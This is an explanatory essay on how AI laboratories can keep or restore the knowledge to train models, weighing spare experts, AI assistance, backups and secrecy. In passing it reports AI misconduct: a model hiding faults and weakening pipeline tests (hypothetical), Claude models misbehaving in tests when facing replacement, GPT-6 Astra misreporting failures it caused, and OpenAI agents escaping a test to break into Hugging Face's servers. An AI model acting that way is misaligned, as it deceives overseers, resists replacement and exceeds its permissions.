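If a model can read the records, run the training code and notice faults, a developer may no longer depend on a few experts. The developer would instead depend on the model, which it could also lose.

### What AI does inside the laboratories

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. The company aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

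OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, described the agents' performance as uneven. Udinmwen (2026) gives the main figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. A developer recovering from a loss needs both skills to complete a training run and then serve the new model to customers.

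Anthropic's models also write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research, according to its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Alphabet reports that AI generates about half of new code at Google. These shares are weak evidence of how much know-how the models hold, since an engineer may have decided exactly what the code should do before a model wrote it.

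A better measure is how much faster the work goes. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had earlier estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating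 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

Individual researchers report a far larger effect. Anthropic staff told METR informally that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. That sounds inconsistent with a doubling, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how both could be true. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so she assumes, roughly, that:

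research output = √(labour × computing power)

Models improve through bigger training runs as well as better methods, so doubling overall progress means finding better methods two to three times as fast. With the same computing power, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because the easiest improvements run out sooner. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she calls her estimate very uncertain.

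### Copying a model

A model has some advantages over a human expert. It can read all 114 pages of Meta's OPT logbook in about a minute and answer questions about them at any hour. It doesn't retire or join a competitor, and a backup of its weights preserves its skills.

But a model can only read what people have recorded. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) describes several papers from a 2026 software architecture conference that used AI to work out the design of existing programs. The tools mostly recovered a program's parts and the dependencies between them, and largely failed to recover the ideas behind the design. Better models may not fix this when the reasons aren't in the files. A model could sometimes rediscover a reason by experiment, for example by training a small model with the setting the original team avoided, but that is slower than reading a decision record.

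A thousand copies of a model also give less protection than they seem to. Suppose six engineers can each do a critical task, and each has a one in ten chance of being unavailable next year. If those chances are independent, the chance of losing all six is one in a million. Now suppose a thousand copies of one model do the task instead, and there is a one in ten chance that a government order, a serious fault or a security breach forces the developer to stop using that model next year. The chance of losing all thousand is still one in ten. Human experts can also be lost together, as earlier cases show, but copies of a model nearly always will be unless the only problem is a broken machine, so they count as one holder when calculating the bus factor.

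Anthropic warns investors about the kind of fault that would affect every copy in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, which includes about 94 pages of risks. According to the passages Nolan quotes, misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) in internal use "could undermine" Anthropic's code and research, and could introduce weaknesses into its systems or the training of future models. Anthropic also warns that it could lose sight of parts of its own operations as it relies more on Claude, and that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned.

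A company lists risks in its prospectus partly to protect itself from lawsuits, so a warning there doesn't mean that it expects the event. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. But smaller faults can also delay a recovery. If a model has weakened the tests for a training pipeline without anyone noticing, a new team could waste a full-size run before discovering the problem.

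The prospectus also shows that Anthropic depends on a few people for decisions, whoever writes its code. Its seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and Nolan's list of notable risks includes the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. These facts don't show how many employees can train a model. The company does intend to rely more on AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to rivals if it fails.

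### Do people learn less when AI does the work?

Human experts can take over from a failed model only if they still know how to do the work. Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin tested part of this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. They gave a random half of the group an AI assistant, then tested everyone's knowledge of the library without AI. The programmers who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

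The gap between programmers with and without AI was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Those without AI had made more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them something. People in the AI group who mainly asked the assistant to explain ideas also learned well, scoring 65% or more, while those who let it do the work tended to score below 40%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the stronger learners may simply have asked better questions.

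Participants took the test right after about an hour's work, so it can't show what either group would remember after a year. The participants were also beginners, and the AI was a chat assistant. An expert starts with much more knowledge, which would tend to reduce the effect of using AI, but a modern agent leaves a person less to do, which would tend to increase it.

The best-known evidence on experts comes from a study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced the tool and in 22.4% in the months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in workload or patients could explain some of the fall. Still, the doctors'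 skill appeared to decline within months, even though each had done more than 2,000 examinations.

Shaw reports that Ford lost critical knowledge by trying to replace people with AI, found this out, and is now trying to hire back senior engineers. Years earlier, she visited a chemical company that had just moved its operators into a central control room with data from the whole plant. The company had less control over the plant than it expected, because operators had been anticipating trouble from smells and changes in sound as they walked around. An AI laboratory could have a similar problem if a model monitors every loss curve and alerts staff only when it detects a fault. The staff would see fewer ordinary curves, so they would be less able to recognize a strange one.

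People may also share less of what they learn. MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarises a mathematical model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. In the model, someone who works hard on their own problem usually also learns general lessons that benefit other people. An accurate AI gives the person a solution, so they make less effort and contribute fewer lessons. General knowledge goes out of date without that effort. If general knowledge falls below a critical level, learning becomes less worthwhile, people make even less effort, and the knowledge can collapse.

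In this model, very accurate AI does more harm than moderately accurate AI, and the economists propose temporarily halting AI agents, then permanently capping their accuracy. The evidence for their theory is so far suggestive, such as falling activity on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. A company has easier remedies than a whole society. It can pay engineers to share what they learn, and the economists say better sharing makes collapse less likely.

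### Restarting without the model that ran the pipeline

Suppose a developer's newest model has spent a year writing most changes to the training code, watching runs overnight and restarting them after chips fail. Investigators then discover that it has been hiding faults in its work, and the company switches it off. The weights, data, cluster and staff all survive, but the staff need the training code to train a replacement, and few of them have closely read the last year of changes. The fastest way to learn about the code would be to ask the model that wrote it, but they no longer trust that model. They must either check a year of code or return to an older version and redo a year of improvements.

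They would also work much more slowly. In Cotra's formula, cutting labour to a tenth while computing power stays the same cuts research output to about 32% of its earlier level, so a three-month project would take nine and a half months. The delay would be shorter for repeating known work, which needs less research, and longer if the staff have lost their own skills.

Companies have faced milder versions of this problem. In October 2021 a faulty change disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. The outage also disabled internal tools that engineers normally used to repair such faults, so the company had to send people to the data centres.

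Electricity companies plan for the same difficulty. Most large power stations need electricity from the grid to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, so they can't restart by themselves after a total blackout. Grid operators therefore keep some stations that can start without the grid, which is called a "black start". These are often hydroelectric dams, or gas turbines with a diesel generator or battery. The operator uses one of them to power a line to a larger station, starts that station, and reconnects customers in small blocks so that demand never exceeds supply. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, operators restored the grid within about sixteen hours, using hydroelectric stations and connections to France and Morocco.

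An AI developer could restart in similar stages. A few engineers, helped by a model that doesn't depend on the failed one, would first get the cluster and an old version of the code working. They would then train a small model, compare its loss curve with saved ones, and repeat this at larger sizes until they had a model good enough to help with the full run. The starting model must already be on machines the developer controls, and someone should have tried the procedure beforehand.

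An older model from the same company is the easiest backup to arrange. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its other models stayed online. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives some idea of how much slower work might be with an older model. It randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. Taking 1.8 times as long is inconvenient, but far better than working without AI. The main weakness of this backup is that an older model from the same pipeline may share the fault that disabled the new one, or fall under the same order.

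A rival's model is less likely to share the fault, and it may be just as capable. But the developer would have to show its secret training code to a competitor, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial terms have barred customers from using their models to build competing ones. A government order that covered every frontier developer would remove this option.

Open-weight models are a better match for the black-start generator. Once a developer has downloaded the weights, no supplier can switch them off, and the developer can run them on its own cluster without showing anyone the code. The best ones are some months behind the frontier, but METR's pilot suggests that a somewhat older model is still very useful. A law could still forbid their use, and the developer would have to check them for hidden faults.

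Staff who still practise their skills can work without any model. They can also judge whether a fallback model's advice is sensible, so they are valuable even when a good one is available. To keep enough of these people, a laboratory could have each critical team train a small model every few months with the laboratory's newest AI system switched off. This would reduce productivity somewhat, and the medical study suggests that an occasional reminder of old skills might not be enough.

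### What a model could rebuild today

AI systems are improving very fast on tasks with checkable answers. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and in its original measurements the length of task that leading models could complete was doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks in November and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Developers' unreleased models are probably even better.

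Real work at the laboratories looks harder for AI agents than the tasks METR measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), reports that agents inside OpenAI reach 80% reliability only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes, and agents inside Google only on tasks of about nine minutes. Naam's estimate based on METR's measurements, at the same reliability, is 26.7 hours. Part of the gap arises because the collections of tasks differ, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But a team rebuilding a model would face the same kind of messy work as the laboratories.

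Models are weakest where someone has to judge whether a result makes sense. According to Newsroom America, METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

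*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own setup had caused them. By contrast, when SmolLM3 scored badly, the Hugging Face engineers looked for a fault in their own code.

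Such mistakes matter more in a long project. Suppose a rebuild consists of 20 tasks, and a model succeeds at half its attempts. If tests catch every failure, the model can try again until it succeeds, and each task takes two attempts on average. If the tests miss one failure in ten, about 9% of accepted results are wrong, and the chance that all 20 are right is 15%. If they miss one failure in a hundred, that chance rises to 82%. A good set of tests, written before the loss, could therefore help the rebuild more than a somewhat better model would.

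With complete code, data and tests, a current model could probably rebuild a small language model such as GPT-2 with no expert present, since a single script already handles most of the steps. It could also help capable engineers without frontier experience through much of a larger rebuild by explaining old code, moving it to new chips and checking runs. Nobody has publicly tested whether a model could restore a frontier system alone. Judging by the November measurements, a model probably couldn't do this reliably, because a full-size run can fail in ways that no saved test covers. The developer would still need someone who could tell a real result from a broken experiment.

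## How should a lab weigh spare holders of knowledge against secrecy?

A developer that still needs people who can tell a real result from a broken experiment has to decide how many of them to keep. Each additional person makes it less likely that nobody will be left who can do a critical task, but that person could also take the company's methods to a rival or accidentally reveal confidential information. Keeping a second copy of a model's weights involves a similar tradeoff, because the copy protects against loss in a fire but could itself be stolen.

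Developers don't publish how often their experts leave or leak, so the probabilities used here only illustrate how the trade-off works. The evidence on particular measures comes mostly from expert opinion, the wartime atomic bomb project and press reports about OpenAI. None of it shows how long an AI company took to recover from a loss.

### Loss and leak

Suppose a task has n holders. Over a year, each has a probability p of becoming unavailable and a probability q of leaking what they know, and what happens to one has no bearing on the others. Then:

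chance that nobody is left = p^n

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If p is 20% and q is 1%, a lab with one holder has a 20% chance of losing the knowledge and a 1% chance of a leak. With three holders, the chance of loss falls to 0.8% and the chance of a leak rises to about 3%. Each extra holder divides the chance of loss by five and adds roughly one percentage point to the chance of a leak.

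The right number of holders depends on how much harm a loss would do compared with a leak. A third holder cuts the chance of loss by 3.2 percentage points, so the company should want one unless a leak would do more than about three times as much harm as a loss. A fourth cuts that chance by only 0.64 of a point, which is worthwhile only if a loss would do at least one and a half times as much harm as a leak. A company that considered the two equally harmful would stop at three.

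A developer with 50 separate critical tasks needs more holders for each, because it wants every task covered:

chance that some task has nobody = 1 − (1 − p^n)^50

If each task has two holders, there is an 87% chance that at least one task will have none left by the end of the year. With four holders per task, the chance falls to about 8%.

A lab that wants four people to know each of its 50 tasks needs 200 people if each person covers one task. If each has a 1% chance of leaking something in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is 87%. With 50 people covering four tasks each, that chance falls to 39%, but each of them could leak the secrets of four tasks. On average, two tasks a year are exposed either way, so cross-training saves salaries without reducing how much leaks.

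Many critical tasks involve little that a rival would want to steal. Keeping the network between the chips stable takes a lot of skill, but learning how one company does it would probably help a competitor less than learning its data mixture. A developer can teach such tasks to as many people as its budget allows and be more cautious about sharing knowledge of the others.

### People who leave together

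The formula p^n assumes that holders leave independently, but colleagues on one team share a manager, pay dates and often friends, and a rival may try to hire them as a group. The nationality restriction of June 2026 could have removed people from every team at once.

In this example, each holder's total risk is still 20%, but five percentage points of it come from a single event that would remove every holder at once. The rest of the risk remains independent.

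| Holders of a task | Chance of a leak | Nobody left, if departures are independent | Nobody left, with a 5% chance of a group departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.16% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Adding holders never brings the chance of loss below 5%, because a single event could remove all of them at once, and each added holder raises the chance of a leak. Engineers call the failure of several backups from one shared cause a common-cause failure. In 2011, for example, a single tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

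Separating the people who hold the knowledge helps more than adding new ones. If the company splits its four holders into two pairs whose group departures are independent, the chance that nobody is left falls from 5.1% to about 0.5%. The chance of a leak stays the same because the number of holders hasn't changed. Pairs in different cities under different managers are fairly close to independent, though a government order or the company's collapse would still affect both.

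A single resignation can also cause both a loss and a leak. If a quarter of departing holders join a rival and use their knowledge there, each holder's chance of leaking, q, is at least 5%. At 5%, the chance of a leak with three holders is 14%, and the third is worth having only if a loss would do at least about 1.4 times as much harm as a leak.

Security specialists worry about former employees. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts on how outsiders might obtain a developer's algorithmic secrets. The experts rated some routes, including exposed passwords and former employees, as feasible even for an amateur with up to $1,000 to spend. They were most concerned about human sources in general, including staff who say too much at a conference or a party.

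### Splitting a key

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids much of this trade-off when the secret is a number, such as an encryption key. The owner turns the number into several shares. Any group with enough shares can recover the number, and a smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and its owner wants any two of five people to be able to recover it. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. Each person receives one point on the line. The points are at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their heights are 10, 13, 16, 19 and 22. Two points fix a line, so the second and fifth people can work out the slope, (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3, and follow the line back to x = 0, where its height is 7.

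The second person alone knows only that the line passes through 13 at x = 2, which is true of many lines. If the slope and the secret are whole numbers, she can still tell that the secret is odd. Real systems remove this clue by working with remainders after division by a large prime number. To require three people for recovery, the owner uses a parabola instead of a line.

The company loses the key only if at least four of the five people become unavailable, and an outsider gets it only if at least two leak their shares:

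loss = 5 × 0.2^4 × 0.8 + 0.2^5 ≈ 0.7%

leak = 1 − 0.99^5 − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99^4 ≈ 0.1%

Giving three people the whole key leaves the chance of loss about the same but makes a leak thirty times more likely. Requiring three people out of five would cut the chance of a leak to about 0.001% but raise the chance of loss to nearly 6%.

Model weights are too bulky to hand out in this way, but the company can encrypt them, store copies in several places and split only the key. A thief who steals a drive then gets nothing usable. Brass-Gershovich and his colleagues recommend split keys for a developer's most sensitive secrets at the third of their five security levels and above. The protection covers only stored copies, because the chips need decrypted weights to run the model.

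A split key can also lock out its owner. If four of the five keyholders resign together, the backup survives but nobody can read it. The company should issue new key shares whenever someone leaves and place one or two of them outside the team, perhaps with a bank or a law firm.

### Why nobody can split a skill

A lab can split a key into two shares and recombine them later, but two engineers who each half understand a noisy loss curve may both miss the fault. The lab also can't encrypt an engineer's tacit knowledge and store it until a colleague needs it. If she can do the task, she takes the whole skill with her wherever she goes, including to conferences and her next employer.

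A company can divide the work, though, so that each person sees only what their own task needs. This compartmentalisation makes some losses more likely. Suppose six people hold a training recipe with three parts. If all six know the whole recipe, the chance that the company loses it is 0.006%, and the chance that somebody leaks all of it is about 6%. If a different pair knows each part instead, the chance that all three parts leak falls below one in 100,000. But the chance that at least one part has nobody left who knows it rises to about 12%, and the recipe may be useless without that part.

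Partial leaks remain as likely as before, and they can do a lot of damage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The idea is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Weights are much easier to guard. RAND (2024) had earlier pointed out that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a company can watch for copying, whereas an engineer can leave with a model's architecture memorized. Even so, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably two.

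### Compartments at an AI company

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, to show how compartments work. Her team selects training data, and she needs to know how another team's secret recipe responds to different data mixtures. In a company with almost no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.

At the second level, Dr. Chen's manager asks the recipe team, which sends her a summary. At the third level, the team has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreements, and the summary is sent through a channel that logs every transfer. At the fourth level, two authorised people must approve the request, and her copy contains a marker that would identify it if it leaked. At the fifth level, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and two people carry the summary to her building on a removable drive.

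Each step makes theft harder. The framework covers the availability of systems and knowledge only where it affects secrecy, so it doesn't address who could replace the recipe team. Sharing the recipe in a chat channel is careless, but it leaves dozens of people with a copy. From the second level up, Dr. Chen has only a summary and couldn't rebuild the recipe if the team left.

The strictest levels could slow a recovery in other ways. The fourth level requires working copies of sensitive data to expire, so the company must keep a complete set in its designated storage. The fifth allows no exceptions to its restrictions even when systems are down, when a recovery team would most want one. It also limits some secrets to staff with one country's security clearance, bans remote work on them and may require people to live on site. Many AI researchers would probably rather work elsewhere, so these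 rules could raise p while lowering q.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worthwhile, although both sides accepted that they improved security and were costly. RAND thinks a company could probably reach the third level of security without changing beyond recognition, although staff would notice the constraints. Lambert's advice against silos implies that even this level would slow a laboratory down.

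A lab could partly reconcile the two aims by teaching its older training recipes to many people and keeping its newest methods among a few. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a secret method that halves the computing power needed for training gives its owner a lead of about eight months. The recipe for last year's model has therefore lost much of its value to rivals, but the lab would need it to restore the model its customers use. This approach works less well if the old recipe contains an idea that nobody else has found yet.

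### The Manhattan Project and its critics

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what their job required. Most of the workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, didn't know they were helping to make a bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, won an exception for its scientists, who could discuss the whole problem at a weekly meeting.

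Several scientists thought the compartmentalization rules did harm. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks, largely because of them. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who first urged the government to study atomic weapons, argued that the rules delayed the bomb by separating people who held facts that made sense only when combined.

Richard Feynman, who led a group that did calculations at Los Alamos, later recalled that young soldiers were running bomb calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they invented better methods, worked nights and finished nine problems in the next three months. Feynman also described how visitors from Los Alamos found staff at Oak Ridge storing uranium in a way that could have started an accidental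 chain reaction. Nobody had told the staff that this could happen.

Openness at Los Alamos also helped the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. Stricter limits on sharing information might have kept some of the design from him, but he worked on implosion, which was central to the design, and needed to know a good deal of it anyway.

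Feynman told his stories decades later, and the soldiers may have worked faster partly because they now believed in the job. Still, the first story is relevant to spare holders because someone who knows what a calculation is for can notice when the answer makes no sense, and a stand-in for an absent expert has to be able to do that. An AI company that limits a junior engineer to one step of a training run may never find out whether she could manage the whole run.

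### What the measures cost

The main measures affect loss and leaks differently.

| Measure | Chance of loss | Chance of a leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-training | Lower | Higher, where the task involves secrets | Experts' time |
| Rotation of duties | Lower | Mixed, since it exposes misuse but widens access | Slower work at each handover |
| Second team | Much lower, if it is separate from the first | Higher | Salaries and computing power |
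| Recovery drills | Lower | Little change | Time on the cluster |
| Off-site weight backups | Lower for weights only | Little change, if encrypted with a split key | Looking after the keys |
| Two-person approval | Higher, if only a few people can approve | Lower | Delay |
| Compartmentalisation | Higher | Lower | Slower research and fewer stand-ins |

Cross-training is fairly cheap compared with a training run. Suppose a capable engineer needs two months to learn a task, with an expert helping for a quarter of that time. Training one more person for each of 50 tasks then takes about ten person-years. Top engineers at big technology firms earned $540,000 a year on average, and at that rate the cross-training costs $5.6 million. RAND's 2024 report cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, which is a small model by current standards. A lab would probably find it harder to free its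 experts to teach than to fund the training.

A second team of 20 people, each covering several tasks, would cost about $11 million a year in pay at the same rate. The team would also need enough computing power to stay in practice, and 20 more people would know the company's secrets. The American government accepted similar drawbacks when it kept two laboratories able to judge nuclear weapon designs. An AI company could reduce the cost by having its second team work on a useful product, such as the smaller models it sells.

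RAND recommends job rotation and compulsory holidays at its fourth security level because misuse is more likely to come to light when somebody else takes over a job. The company also finds out whether anybody else can do the job. Rotating staff within a compartment gives stand-ins practice without spreading secrets further, but rotating them between the most sensitive compartments would conflict with the fifth level, under which nobody works in two of them.

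Recovery drills matter because a list of knowledge holders often includes people who can't do the task. If each person listed has an 80% chance of being available but only a 70% chance of being able to do the task, the chance of both is 56%. With three such people, the chance of having nobody suitable is 8.5%, about ten times the 0.8% the company would calculate if it assumed all three were capable. A useful drill would pick the absent experts at random, then ask the others to restore a backup and train a small model. Four drills a year, each using 1/300 of the computing power of a full-size run, would together use about 1.3% of the computing power of one such run.

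Two-person approval is a sensible rule for copying weights or changing who can read them. But if only two people in the company can approve, there is a 36% chance that at least one will be gone within a year. If any two people from a list of five can approve, the chance of a deadlock falls to 0.7%, the same as for the split key. The rule works less well for decisions during a training run, because the training loss may jump at three in the morning, when a second approver may be hard to reach.

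### Promises to keep the weights

Keeping copies of the weights is the cheapest protection, and Anthropic has made an unusually firm commitment to do so. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) covers every model it has released publicly and every model it puts to significant internal use from then on. It has promised to keep the weights for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", as quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that this went beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories.

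Anthropic made its model deprecation commitments mainly for reasons other than disaster recovery. One was that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement by a newer version. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the drawbacks of retiring models for users and researchers, and the possible welfare of the models. Opus 3, which the company retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, which includes an interview with the model about its retirement.

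Anthropic's promise preserves older models that could help engineers after a loss. Storing the files costs little, but keeping old models available to the public is expensive, and Anthropic doesn't promise to do that for all of them. If Anthropic closed, the promise would end, and perhaps nobody else would have a copy. A developer could cover that case by leaving an encrypted copy with a trustee and splitting the key among several institutions.

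Most other public commitments concern theft. Anthropic's compliance framework describes how it protects weights and responds to safety incidents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff. No frontier developer is publicly known to have promised to keep a minimum number of people who know how to do each critical task. Such a promise would be harder to check than a backup, and rivals might learn from it whom to recruit.

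### OpenAI in October 2026

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he had spent three and a half years at the company and written the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but warned that the inevitable failures matter more as the technology becomes more capable, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

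Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants and to release frontier models with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants*). The aim is to keep one person's mistake from leading to disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

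Robinson was asking for spare safeguards, not spare holders, but the arithmetic is similar. If each of three independent checks misses a fault one time in ten, all three miss it one time in a thousand. They will all miss it much more often if the reviewers are rushing to meet the same launch date. The checks also let more people into the secret, since reviewers must learn how a system works to judge it. OpenAI's plan to work more with outside testers has the same drawback.

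OpenAI had already lost three safety researchers in a dispute over what outsiders may learn. On 1 October, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dismissed them for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Within about a week the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter with their own account. OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns.

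The researchers described their conduct as closer to ordinary work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. The letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a clear rule or misjudged an unclear one.

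In either case, OpenAI lost three people at once in order to protect information. Nobody has reported that any of them was the only person who could do a critical task. The researchers said the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking freely about safety. If staff become equally cautious with colleagues on other teams, fewer people will learn enough to stand in for an expert. The logged channel in RAND's third level might prevent some of these disputes, because researchers would have a record that the company had approved what they shared, though they would have to wait for that approval.

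## What do laws, standards and other industries require?

American rules require a nuclear plant with one operating reactor to have at least two licensed operators and two licensed senior operators on every shift. An operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must work 40 hours under a licensed colleague before running the reactor again.

No AI law in force in the EU, California or New York sets a minimum number of people who must know how to do a given task, or requires those people to stay in practice. Most of these laws aim to prevent accidents and misuse, so any help they give to a company rebuilding a lost system is a side effect.

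### Scoring knowledge loss in nuclear plants

The shift rules don't cover the engineers and technicians who keep a plant working over decades. For them, many plants use a scoring method from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body. It first published advice on the problem in *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (2006), when many experts were retiring. The current version, from 2017, is in IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*. Managers give each employee two scores from 1 to 5 and multiply them:

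total risk = attrition factor × position factor

The attrition factor measures how soon the person is likely to leave. It is 5 for someone who will probably leave this year or next, and 1 for someone who will probably stay at least until the sixth year. The position factor measures how critical and hard to replace their knowledge is. It is 5 if the knowledge is unique and undocumented and a successor would need three to five years of training, and 1 if a new recruit could do the job with little extra training. If the product of the two factors is 20 or more, immediate action is required, such as having a successor shadow the expert. This happens only when one factor is 5 and the other is at least 4.

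At a hypothetical AI laboratory, only one engineer can keep a full-size training run stable. She has written little down and has no plans to leave. The manager of the computers that run the tests is leaving in the spring, but he has documented his work, and a recruit could learn it in one to two years.

| Post | Attrition factor | Position factor | Total | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | 1 | 5 | 5 | Lowest of four |
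| Test manager | 5 | 3 | 15 | Third of four |

The test manager scores three times as high, although the laboratory could replace him far more easily. The IAEA partly corrects for this by recommending a plan to retain the knowledge of anyone whose position factor is 5, whatever their total score.

The attrition factor suits people who retire on a predictable date, but AI engineers more often leave because a rival makes them an offer. If the training engineer has a 20% chance of leaving each year, she has a 67% chance of leaving within five years, yet she scores 1 because she hasn't announced any plan to leave. A laboratory could give a 5 to everyone a rival might hire. The position factor alone would then determine the ranking, which might be better for an AI company.

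The IAEA also warns that managers tend to rate high performers as irreplaceable. A brilliant researcher whose colleagues all understand her methods should get a lower position factor than an average engineer who is the only one who can restart the cluster.

Scoring people one at a time can miss the risk of several leaving together, so the IAEA also suggests that managers compare the number of people needed for each skill with the number available. In its example, a small simulator unit needs three people for instrumentation and control and has none. After one retirement and two planned moves, the unit will also be short of people for three more of its five skills. An AI laboratory could use the same check to see which skills it would be short of if it lost everyone with a foreign passport, or everyone who reports to one manager.

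The IAEA offers its method as advice and states that the method doesn't represent a consensus of its member countries. The South African electricity company Eskom includes the two factors in its *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024), which also covers knowledge that its suppliers might lose. The IAEA considers the method proven, but its evidence is case studies from the plants, which can't show how much knowledge the plants would have lost without the method.

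### Documentation duties for AI developers

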